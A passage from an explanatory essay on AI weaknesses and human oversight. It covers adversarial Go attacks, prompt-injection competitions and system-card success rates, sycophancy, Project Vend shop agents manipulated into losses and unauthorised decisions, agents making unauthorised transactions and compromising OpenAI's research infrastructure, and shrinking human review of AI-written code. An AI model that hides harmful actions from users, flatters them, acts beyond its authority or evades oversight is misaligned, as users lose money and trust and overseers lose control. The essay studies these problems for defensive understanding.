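Some apparent failures may come from an unclear question. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, objected that the car might already be at the car wash. After adding that the dirty car was in the driveway, the commenter found that two Claude models that had failed all ten of Wunderlich's attempts answered correctly. Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away* polled six models, including GPT-5.4, and all six answered correctly when the choice was to walk or "take my car". Both tests were small, but they suggest that a clearer question helps.

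*The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, replies that a listener should assume the ordinary situation unless told otherwise. The question supports this, because someone whose car was already at the car wash would not normally ask whether to drive there. A model that needs to be told where the car is will make mistakes with real users, who leave out what seems obvious.

Ambiguity is a more serious problem for large test sets. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found 42% of GSM8K questions invalid. A faulty question can lower a model's score with or without a distraction, so faulty questions alone don't explain the large drops Apple found. However, a badly chosen extra clause could make a question ambiguous. Li and colleagues guarded against ambiguity by requiring at least four of five raters to agree on each answer. They rejected questions with debatable answers, such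 as one that assumed jewellers don't replace watch batteries. Most models still did worse than the raters on the remaining questions.

People also get the car-wash question wrong. Of the 10,000 who answered it for Wunderlich, only 71.5% chose to drive, so a wrong answer is little evidence that a model reasons differently from people. But that figure comes from different people, and most of those who answered wrongly could probably see their mistake if they thought again. A model that chose to walk in ten out of ten attempts missed the problem every time.

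### Why patches leave the cause in place

A developer who hears about the car-wash question can add it to the training data with the right answer. The model may then learn that a car must be present to be washed, or it may only learn to connect "car wash" with "drive". With that new shortcut, it would tell someone to drive to the car wash even if they only wanted to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues warn that models may already score higher because the question is well known.

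Instructions to think more carefully have a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check whether a request was feasible greatly improved its score, but every question they used contained an impossible premise, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Li and colleagues tested three such instructions on four models with their paired questions. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by about 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering made it take unnecessary precautions 5 percentage points more often and barely improved its other answers.

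An instruction that works alone can also fail in a real product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 attempts with a set of reasoning instructions. When the same instructions were part of two longer prompts, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one prompt and 6 of 20 with the other.

To show that a model no longer relies on a shortcut, researchers would need to test it on pairs of questions that its developers had never seen. Its answer should change whenever a relevant fact changes and stay the same when only the wording, language or surrounding text changes. In an open model, the score for the car wash should favour driving at every distance instead of rising and falling with the score for coffee. The tests should also use different cues, such as a low price at a shop that cannot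 do the job. If the model ignored distance but still chose the shop for its low price, its developers would have removed one shortcut but not its tendency to rely on shortcuts. An attacker who can choose the wording could exploit that tendency.

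## Why capable systems are easily manipulated

A system can fail very rarely in ordinary use and still be easy to manipulate. Its average failure rate measures how often it fails for people who want it to work, but an attacker can keep looking for an input that makes it fail.

### The difference between chance and search

If each attempt to make a system misbehave independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is the same calculation as pass@k, but it counts the attacker's successes instead of the system's.

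Attackers often do better than this because they learn from each attempt. A lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. A model's replies can give similar feedback. If one version of an attack gets a flat refusal and another gets a partial answer, the attacker knows to develop the second.

An attacker may also be able to reuse a weakness after finding it. Suppose two systems each fail on 10% of attempts on average. System A always fails on the same tasks, so once an attacker finds one of them, the attack works every time and other people can copy it. System B fails at random, so an attacker never has more than a 10% chance of success on a single attempt.

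The distinction can be written as two formulas:

average failure = Σ q(x) × f(x)

worst-case failure = the largest f(x) among inputs the attacker can produce

Here f(x) is the chance that the system fails on input x, and q(x) is the share of ordinary users' requests that consist of that input. An input that makes up one in a billion requests adds at most a billionth to the average failure rate, so developers who test on typical requests will probably never see it. But if the system always fails on that input, its worst-case failure rate is 100%.

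### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

The board game Go provided a clear test of whether a system can be good enough at its task to have no such inputs left, because the best programs play far better than any person. Two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, which had learned mainly by playing against itself.

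Researchers trained an attacking program in games against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but could not see the network's weights. Trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the attacker won more than 97% of games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

The attacker played Go so badly that even amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, because KataGo did not detect that the whole ring was about to be captured. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move.

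*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. One was the work of KataGo's developer, who had already added examples of the ring attack to the program's training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but further training raised that attacker's win rate to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. Another new attacker found an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

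For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender trained against it. The final defender beat all earlier attackers, but a newly trained attacker won 81% of games against it with less than 5% of the defender's computation. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different design, but the ring attack still worked.

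The second defence offered partial protection, since attackers won less often when the defended program searched for longer. The results also come from only one game, on programs from 2022 to 2024. But Go should have been easy to defend, because its rules limit an attacker's moves and the program trains against an opponent from the start. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore the positions in which it is weak. If so, more practice of the same kind would raise its average strength without fixing these weaknesses.

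### Prompt injection

An attacker has far more freedom with a language model than with a Go program, because the model accepts almost any text as input. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read.

Manipulation works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results from tools into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has no separate input for commands. It learns in training to give some parts more authority than others, and like any learned behaviour, this can fail.

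Database programmers had a similar problem when websites pasted visitors' text into database commands, which let visitors type in commands. They largely solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because the same network reads the text and decides what to do.

A model can't ignore every instruction in a document. An agent installing a program has to follow the manual, and one managing an inbox has to act when a colleague asks to move a meeting. The model must judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write an instruction that seems to serve it.

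*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition to find such attacks. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains a hidden instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply, so the user in the email scenario would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

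The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful attacks increased roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of ideas. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

The competition gave attackers more information than they would usually have, including the conversation so far and the exact action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. However, the rates also include every clumsy early attempt, which lowers them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition,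 using only very strong attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 4.7% of single attempts in that test, about nine times its rate in the competition.

### Success rates in 2026

Companies now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, based on 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. The table also includes earlier results for Claude Opus 4.5, and its last column shows what the success rate over repeated attempts would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

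| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If every attempt had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier test) | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier test) | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99.2% |

The measured rates rise more slowly than the last column, most likely because nearly every attack fails in some scenarios while attacks succeed easily in others. An agent's risk therefore depends heavily on what it does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

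An attack success rate of zero applies only to the attacks that testers tried. VentureBeat reports that a tool that adapts its attacks to the model had a single-attempt success rate of 7.03% in coding against the later Claude Opus 4.8. This may reflect stronger attacks rather than a weaker model. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

Comparisons between companies are also difficult. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested the public versions of its competitors' models, which may include safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a larger set of Gray Swan attacks and reports that they succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on, and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's test, so Astra's 8.5% cannot be compared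 with Claude Opus 5's 2.0%. Both companies do report large improvements over their own previous models.

The most encouraging result comes from web browsing, where no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, this result would be compatible with a true success rate for attacks of up to about 2.3%, but attackers do not choose situations at random. The article also notes that OpenAI said the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

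Part of the protection comes from software around the model. Many of Anthropic's products scan tool results for hidden instructions before the model acts on them, and some also block dangerous actions the model attempts. If each layer independently stopped 90% of attacks, only 1% would get past both, but as many as 10% would if the same disguise fooled both layers.

### Sycophancy

Prompt injection needs an attacker, but users can steer a model away from the truth without meaning to. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them even when this makes its answers less accurate. A sycophantic model may confirm a false belief that a user states confidently, or apologize for a correct answer and replace it with a wrong one when the user objects.

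Training on human feedback can cause this, because raters reward answers they like and people tend to like agreement. The bias need not be large. In the standard theory of this kind of training, if the reward exactly reproduces the raters' preferences, the odds that the trained model agrees with the user are

final odds = initial odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

The raters' odds are the odds that they prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user. β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour, and a smaller β allows more change. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, so their odds are 1.5, and the model starts out agreeing half the time. With a β of 0.1, the final odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so a mild preference among raters leads the model to agree 98% of the time.

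The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days, after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. A small user trial before the release had gone well, which is unsurprising because trials based on what people like tend to favour a model that flatters them.

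Newer models appear to do better. Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, with the exception of "wet blanket" responses. Developers could stop a model from giving in to objections by training it never to change its answer, but it would then reject good corrections too, and it could still flatter users or confirm a false belief in its first reply. A useful test of how a model handles objections would therefore measure how often it keeps a right answer when a user merely insists, and how often it gives up a wrong one when the user supplies a good reason.

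### A shop that customers could talk into discounts

Anthropic's Project Vend shows what happens when an agent that tries to please people also controls money. In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces the agent's instructions, which were to make a profit from a vending machine and avoid going bankrupt. Staff placed orders by messaging the agent and soon learned that they could also bargain with it.

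The agent lost money. Employees goaded it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business, though it expected better tools and models to fix most of the failures.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent was upgraded to Claude Sonnet 4, later to Sonnet 4.5, and given better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Weekly losses largely stopped.

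Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credit, which cost the shop revenue too. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots.

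The shop agent still accepted false claims. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee convinced it, without any evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", the agent announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the project's organisers had to step in. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until another employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts.

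Anthropic then let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test the shop. The newspaper reported in December 2025 that its staff had talked the agent into giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that it had agreed to buy as a marketing expense. After the chief executive agent took over supervision, a reporter used forged board documents to get that agent's authority suspended.

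Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The agent also had no good way to check what people told it, so it judged claims about a vote or a board meeting mostly by whether they sounded plausible. The shop's most reliable protections didn't depend on such judgements. For example, if customers must pay through a link before the agent places an order, they can't get the order placed by falsely claiming to have paid.

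The experiment involved unusually determined customers, and Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation. The models are also more than a year old. In OpenAI's more recent tests, agents worked in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and many opportunities for mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, but in only 7.4% when it had a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy made much less difference to the stronger GPT-6 Astra, whose rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

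### Responsiveness and resistance

The shop agent was easy to exploit partly because it did what customers asked, which also made it useful. An agent that refused every unusual request would be safe from most manipulation but would serve customers poorly. Developers have to decide how strictly a system should screen requests, which is harder when attacks are rare.

Suppose one in 10,000 documents contains a hidden instruction, and a filter catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of harmless documents. It will flag about 100 harmless documents for every real attack. A company that blocks everything the filter flags will lose a lot of legitimate work. If employees review the warnings instead, they will find that about 99% are false alarms and may stop reading them carefully.

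Anthropic's tests of its coding agent show this trade-off. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious requests but completed only 91.6% of sensitive requests that the rules allowed. Claude Opus 5 refused slightly fewer malicious requests (89.0%) but completed 99.8% of the permitted ones.

A model can improve on both sides of this trade-off at once by getting better at telling attacks from legitimate requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. But attackers make their requests resemble legitimate ones, so the two groups will always overlap to some extent.

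Another approach is to limit what a deceived model can do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a Microsoft system called FIDES, which uses information flow control. This generally means that ordinary software tracks which information came from untrusted sources and blocks certain actions that depend on it. Such a rule could stop an agent from sending money in response to a stranger's email, however convincing. It would also stop the agent from paying a genuine invoice that arrived the same way unless a person approved it, because the rule doesn't rely on the model's judgement and so the model can't make exceptions.

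### Whether more capable models resist better

Some evidence suggests that more capable models are better at resisting manipulation. Claude Opus 5 is more capable than Claude Opus 4.8 and more resistant to prompt injection, and GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects. Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, and it was also the hardest of them to attack in Anthropic's test. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

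But OpenAI's tests rank the same three models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol was also barely harder to attack than the older GPT-5.5, against which 20.8% of attacks succeeded in Anthropic's test. In the public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack.

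These results make more sense if resistance depends mainly on training against attacks. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker rewarded for finding weaknesses, and credits this training for Astra's gains. A more capable model may learn more from this training, but without it, capability offers much less protection.

This method resembles the repeated rounds of attack and defence in Go, which produced a program that beat familiar attackers and lost to new ones. OpenAI's results may show the same problem. In its own automated tests, hidden instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra. At Astra's rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time, but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time. The two tests use different scenarios, so the comparison is rough. Still, Astra resisted the outside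 attacks much better than Sol did, so its training carried over to some extent. None of the Go defences improved as much against new attackers.

Chawla, Singh and colleagues argue in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains* that as models improve, the risks from incompetence may shrink while those from attackers persist or even grow. Six language models produced the paper's numerical risk ratings, and human experts checked only a sample, so the ratings are weak evidence for this prediction. The reasoning behind it is stronger. Attackers, unlike ordinary mistakes, adapt when a developer fixes a problem, and they can use better AI systems to search for weaknesses. People also give more capable agents access to more accounts and more private data. An attack that succeeds half as often can then do more damage overall if each success exposes a company's payment system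 rather than something of little value.

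## Dependence on human direction, checking and software

Requiring a person to approve an agent's payments protects against manipulation, but the agent then can't do the whole job alone. People contribute at many other points. Suppose a company asks an agent to find and fix whatever slows its network under heavy load. Paid workers have already taught the agent's underlying model what a helpful answer looks like. Someone at the company noticed the slowdown and decided it was worth fixing, someone wrote the tests that show whether a fix works, and a colleague may read the fix before it goes live. If the fix takes the network down anyway, engineers will have to restore it.

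Agents have taken over much of the work in the middle of such a task, but less of the work at the start, where people decide what is worth doing, and at the end, where they decide whether the result is good enough.

### Feedback in training

The workers who compare a model's answers can't rate everything it will ever write. Developers therefore train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers the workers would choose. The usual method gives each answer a score and adjusts the scores to fit

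chance that a worker prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the scores of answers A and B. Equal scores mean an even chance. If A scores one point higher than B, the chance is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. The reward model can then score millions of new answers without further human work.

A small group of people can influence a very widely used model by writing and ranking answers to train it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Companies now employ thousands of people for this work.

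Users rarely notice this dependence, because the workers finish before users receive the product. But the workers' judgement still affects the model, including any bias towards answers that agree with the user. Reinforcement learning on problems that a program can score needs fewer raters, although someone still has to produce the problems and check that the program scores them correctly.

### Choosing the work and setting it up

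Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees take on more responsibility with experience. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing an export button. Later they receive a goal, such as explaining a slow network, and design the approach themselves. The most senior employees decide which problems are worth working on. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but that figure doesn't measure who decided the code was needed.

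In September 2026 OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text produced by the agents its staff use for research. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, since a decision about what to build next takes few words. OpenAI also says directly that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

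Setting up an agent takes work that its users don't see. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) argue in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* that a simple chat window moves complexity from the user to engineers, compliance staff and other specialists. They cite the payments company Klarna, whose customer-service bot handled 2.3 million chats in a month in early 2024, the workload of 700 human agents. The bot relied on decision software, experimentation platforms and compliance controls that customers didn't see.

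The Klarna figures come from the company, and Hasan and colleagues do not measure how much labour moved to the specialists. Still, if a bot did the work of 700 people and needed 50 specialists, the company would need far fewer people, though it would depend heavily on those 50.

### Help while the agent works

OpenAI's September report also estimates how often people step in. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A success rate that includes such tasks overstates what agents do alone. If s is the overall success rate and h is the share of successes in which a person intervened, then

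success without intervention = s × (1 − h)

For example, if agents succeed on 60% of tasks and people intervene in 55% of those successes, the agents succeed without intervention on only 27% of tasks. This may understate their ability, because some tasks would have succeeded without the intervention. OpenAI's figure also doesn't distinguish a brief answer to an agent's question from a correction that keeps the whole task from failing. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the sessions and excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

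Anthropic measures automation on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

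By August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude still did most of it under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Such records may leave out brief human corrections, and a model's estimate of how much AI contributed may be wrong. A consistent bias would make the 26% unreliable but would not easily explain such a steep rise. Outsiders can't check either company's figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

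### A research project with little help

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people choose the question and then mostly leave the agent alone. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. Because the papers were unpublished, an agent could not look up the answers.

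Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and separate funds for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the harness. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They did not get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, although nine of the 11 colleagues who had predicted how the engineering would go expected them to.

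The failures came from poor judgement about the research. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, then abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. But the reviews listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. It is unclear how well the AI reviewers could recognise good research, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

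People intervened twice more, to give the agents an extra day and to ask for clearer writing, so the agents had slightly more help than a fully independent test would allow. But the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers, which could have made them harsher. Two papers are also a very small sample. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, they found nearly all the same problems, so the choice of model and harness probably doesn't fully explain them.

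A short human comment halfway through, such as "this dataset is too small to rule anything out", might have helped more than another day of computing. The study didn't test this, but it would fit OpenAI's finding that many longer tasks succeed only with some intervention.

### Review as the limit

Agents can now produce code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year with the help of AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it takes effect.

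The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company reached its target after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

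AI accounted for only part of the increase. The researchers' main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. People reviewed more code than before but also left much more unreviewed. Of every 100 earlier pull requests, they had reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. For each of those 100 there were now about 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and left about 99 unreviewed.

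The loss of human review caused no obvious drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier review was unnecessary, or the automated reviews were catching enough mistakes. But He and colleagues point out that their measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain, so some problems could appear later.

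Other projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. However, among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

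AI-written code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval.

Human review has become the constraint at Anthropic too, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which describes this as an example of Amdahl's law. The law gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

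overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Here a is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose a team spends 70% of its time writing code and 30% reviewing it. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the team becomes 1/(0.3 + 0.07) ≈ 2.7 times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the team would be only 3.3 times as fast unless it also reviewed faster or reviewed less.

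Supervision of the agents themselves faces the same pressure. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. According to Mint, software screens every action before it happens, and another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated checks. People see about 50 of those records, or one in 2,000.

### When the tests already exist

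Checking takes much less human time when people have already written down what a correct result looks like. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes an example. Jarred Sumner began writing Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript software, in the programming language Zig in 2021. In 2026 he used AI agents to translate it into Rust.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that 64 copies of Claude, working in parallel, translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in about two days. Each change went through two critical AI reviews. At first none of the new code compiled, meaning it could not be turned into a working program. Claude then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours.

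Bun's existing test suite was the crucial advantage. As Willison (2026) points out, the tests were in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version as easily as the original. An agent could change the code, run the tests and see from the failures what to fix next. The Rust compiler also catches some memory errors. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues' agents could not run a test to find out whether their research was interesting or their conclusions justified.

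People still did important work. Sumner decided to attempt the translation and spent most of its 11 days monitoring the agents, reading their output for problems and telling Claude how to change the process. The tests and the original program also recorded years of human decisions about what Bun should do, so the agents didn't have to make them. Tests can only catch mistakes in behaviour that someone thought to test.

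Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has used the new version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed" the change. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral judge, but Willison found evidence of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code. The translation is strong evidence that agents can do very large jobs when the goal is fixed and software can check the results, but much weaker evidence that they could have designed Bun.

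### Repairing the damage

When an agent causes serious damage, people usually have to contain it. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it used for training, then restored the service with tighter restrictions. Its research teams had to reorganise their work to fit these restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

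The share of code that agents write doesn't reflect this kind of work. An agent could save a company an hour on each of a thousand tasks and lose all that time through one accident that takes 20 engineers more than a week to repair. Whether automation saves labour overall therefore depends partly on how rare and reversible the worst failures are.

### Whose competence a score measures

A model's test score also reflects the work of the people who built the software around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. The two runs also used different reasoning settings, but memory probably matters a great deal in this test because an agent must learn from many earlier moves.

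The model earned the extra 37 points by solving the puzzles itself. The harness preserved its reasoning but didn't tell it what to do in any particular environment, much as a notebook helps a person work through a long problem without solving it for them. But a person can usually find a notebook and decide what to write in it, while the model relied on engineers to provide its memory.

A reasonable way to divide the credit is to ask whether the help was general or specific to the task. If the designers finalized the harness before seeing the test and it works equally well on other long tasks, the score is good evidence of what the combined system can do. If they added hints about the test's environments, part of the score measures the designers' own ability to solve those environments. Kirgis and colleagues followed a similar rule, changing their harness only in ways that would help with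 machine-learning research in general.

The best harness for a test depends on what the score is for. To compare models, an evaluator should run them all with the same harness, so 62.7% is the better figure. A company deciding whether to buy the complete product will care more about the score with the software it will use. To judge how much a system depends on people, an evaluator would also need to know who adapts the harness when the work changes. Agents can do some of this. Sumner had Claude modify the process that controlled its own copies, but he read the output and asked for the changes.

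### The person in the loop

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people tend to overlook this kind of help. Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from around 2024, proposes three laws:

- When people see an AI system perform a task, they assume that it is competent at related tasks, and usually overestimate it.
- Most successful AI products have a person somewhere in the loop, whose intelligence "smooths the edges".
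- Unless developers carefully limit where a system operates, it will meet rare special cases that take decades to find and fix.

According to Brooks, the person in the loop may be the user. A search engine can return several poor results because the user will pick out a good one, and a robot vacuum cleaner has a handle so that its owner can lift it out of trouble. In other cases, the company hides the person. Brooks says that remote staff helped San Francisco's driverless cars every couple of minutes, and that a chain of shops without checkouts needed an hour or more of remote work per customer to work out what they had taken.

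Brooks's point about hidden help applies to every figure for agents' success that leaves out human interventions. It doesn't depend on his essay's claims that AI systems' competence is very narrow and that language models cannot reason at all. Those claims now look outdated, since they are hard to reconcile with the Jacobian counterexample or with Bun.

AI systems can need less human help and still depend on it to succeed. Anthropic's automation figures support the view that human help is shrinking, and so does the software company's ability to keep merging code while people reviewed a smaller share of it. But if an agent that once needed 30 minutes of human correction per task now needs three, and would still fail without them, it saves much more labour while remaining just as dependent on a person for success.

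Another reply is that people also depend on tools and colleagues. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed 89% of pull requests before AI wrote most of the code, and nobody took this as a sign that the programmers were incompetent. Human judgement is unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

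Needing a reviewer is not by itself a sign of low ability. A fair comparison with a human team would test whether a group of agents could direct and criticize its own work, as a group of researchers can. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could call on AI reviewers and still failed to change course. The agents that translated Bun came closer to working alone, but they had a finished program to copy and a person watching the process. Even agents that needed neither would depend on people for chips and electricity.

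## Dependence on chips, electricity and human labour

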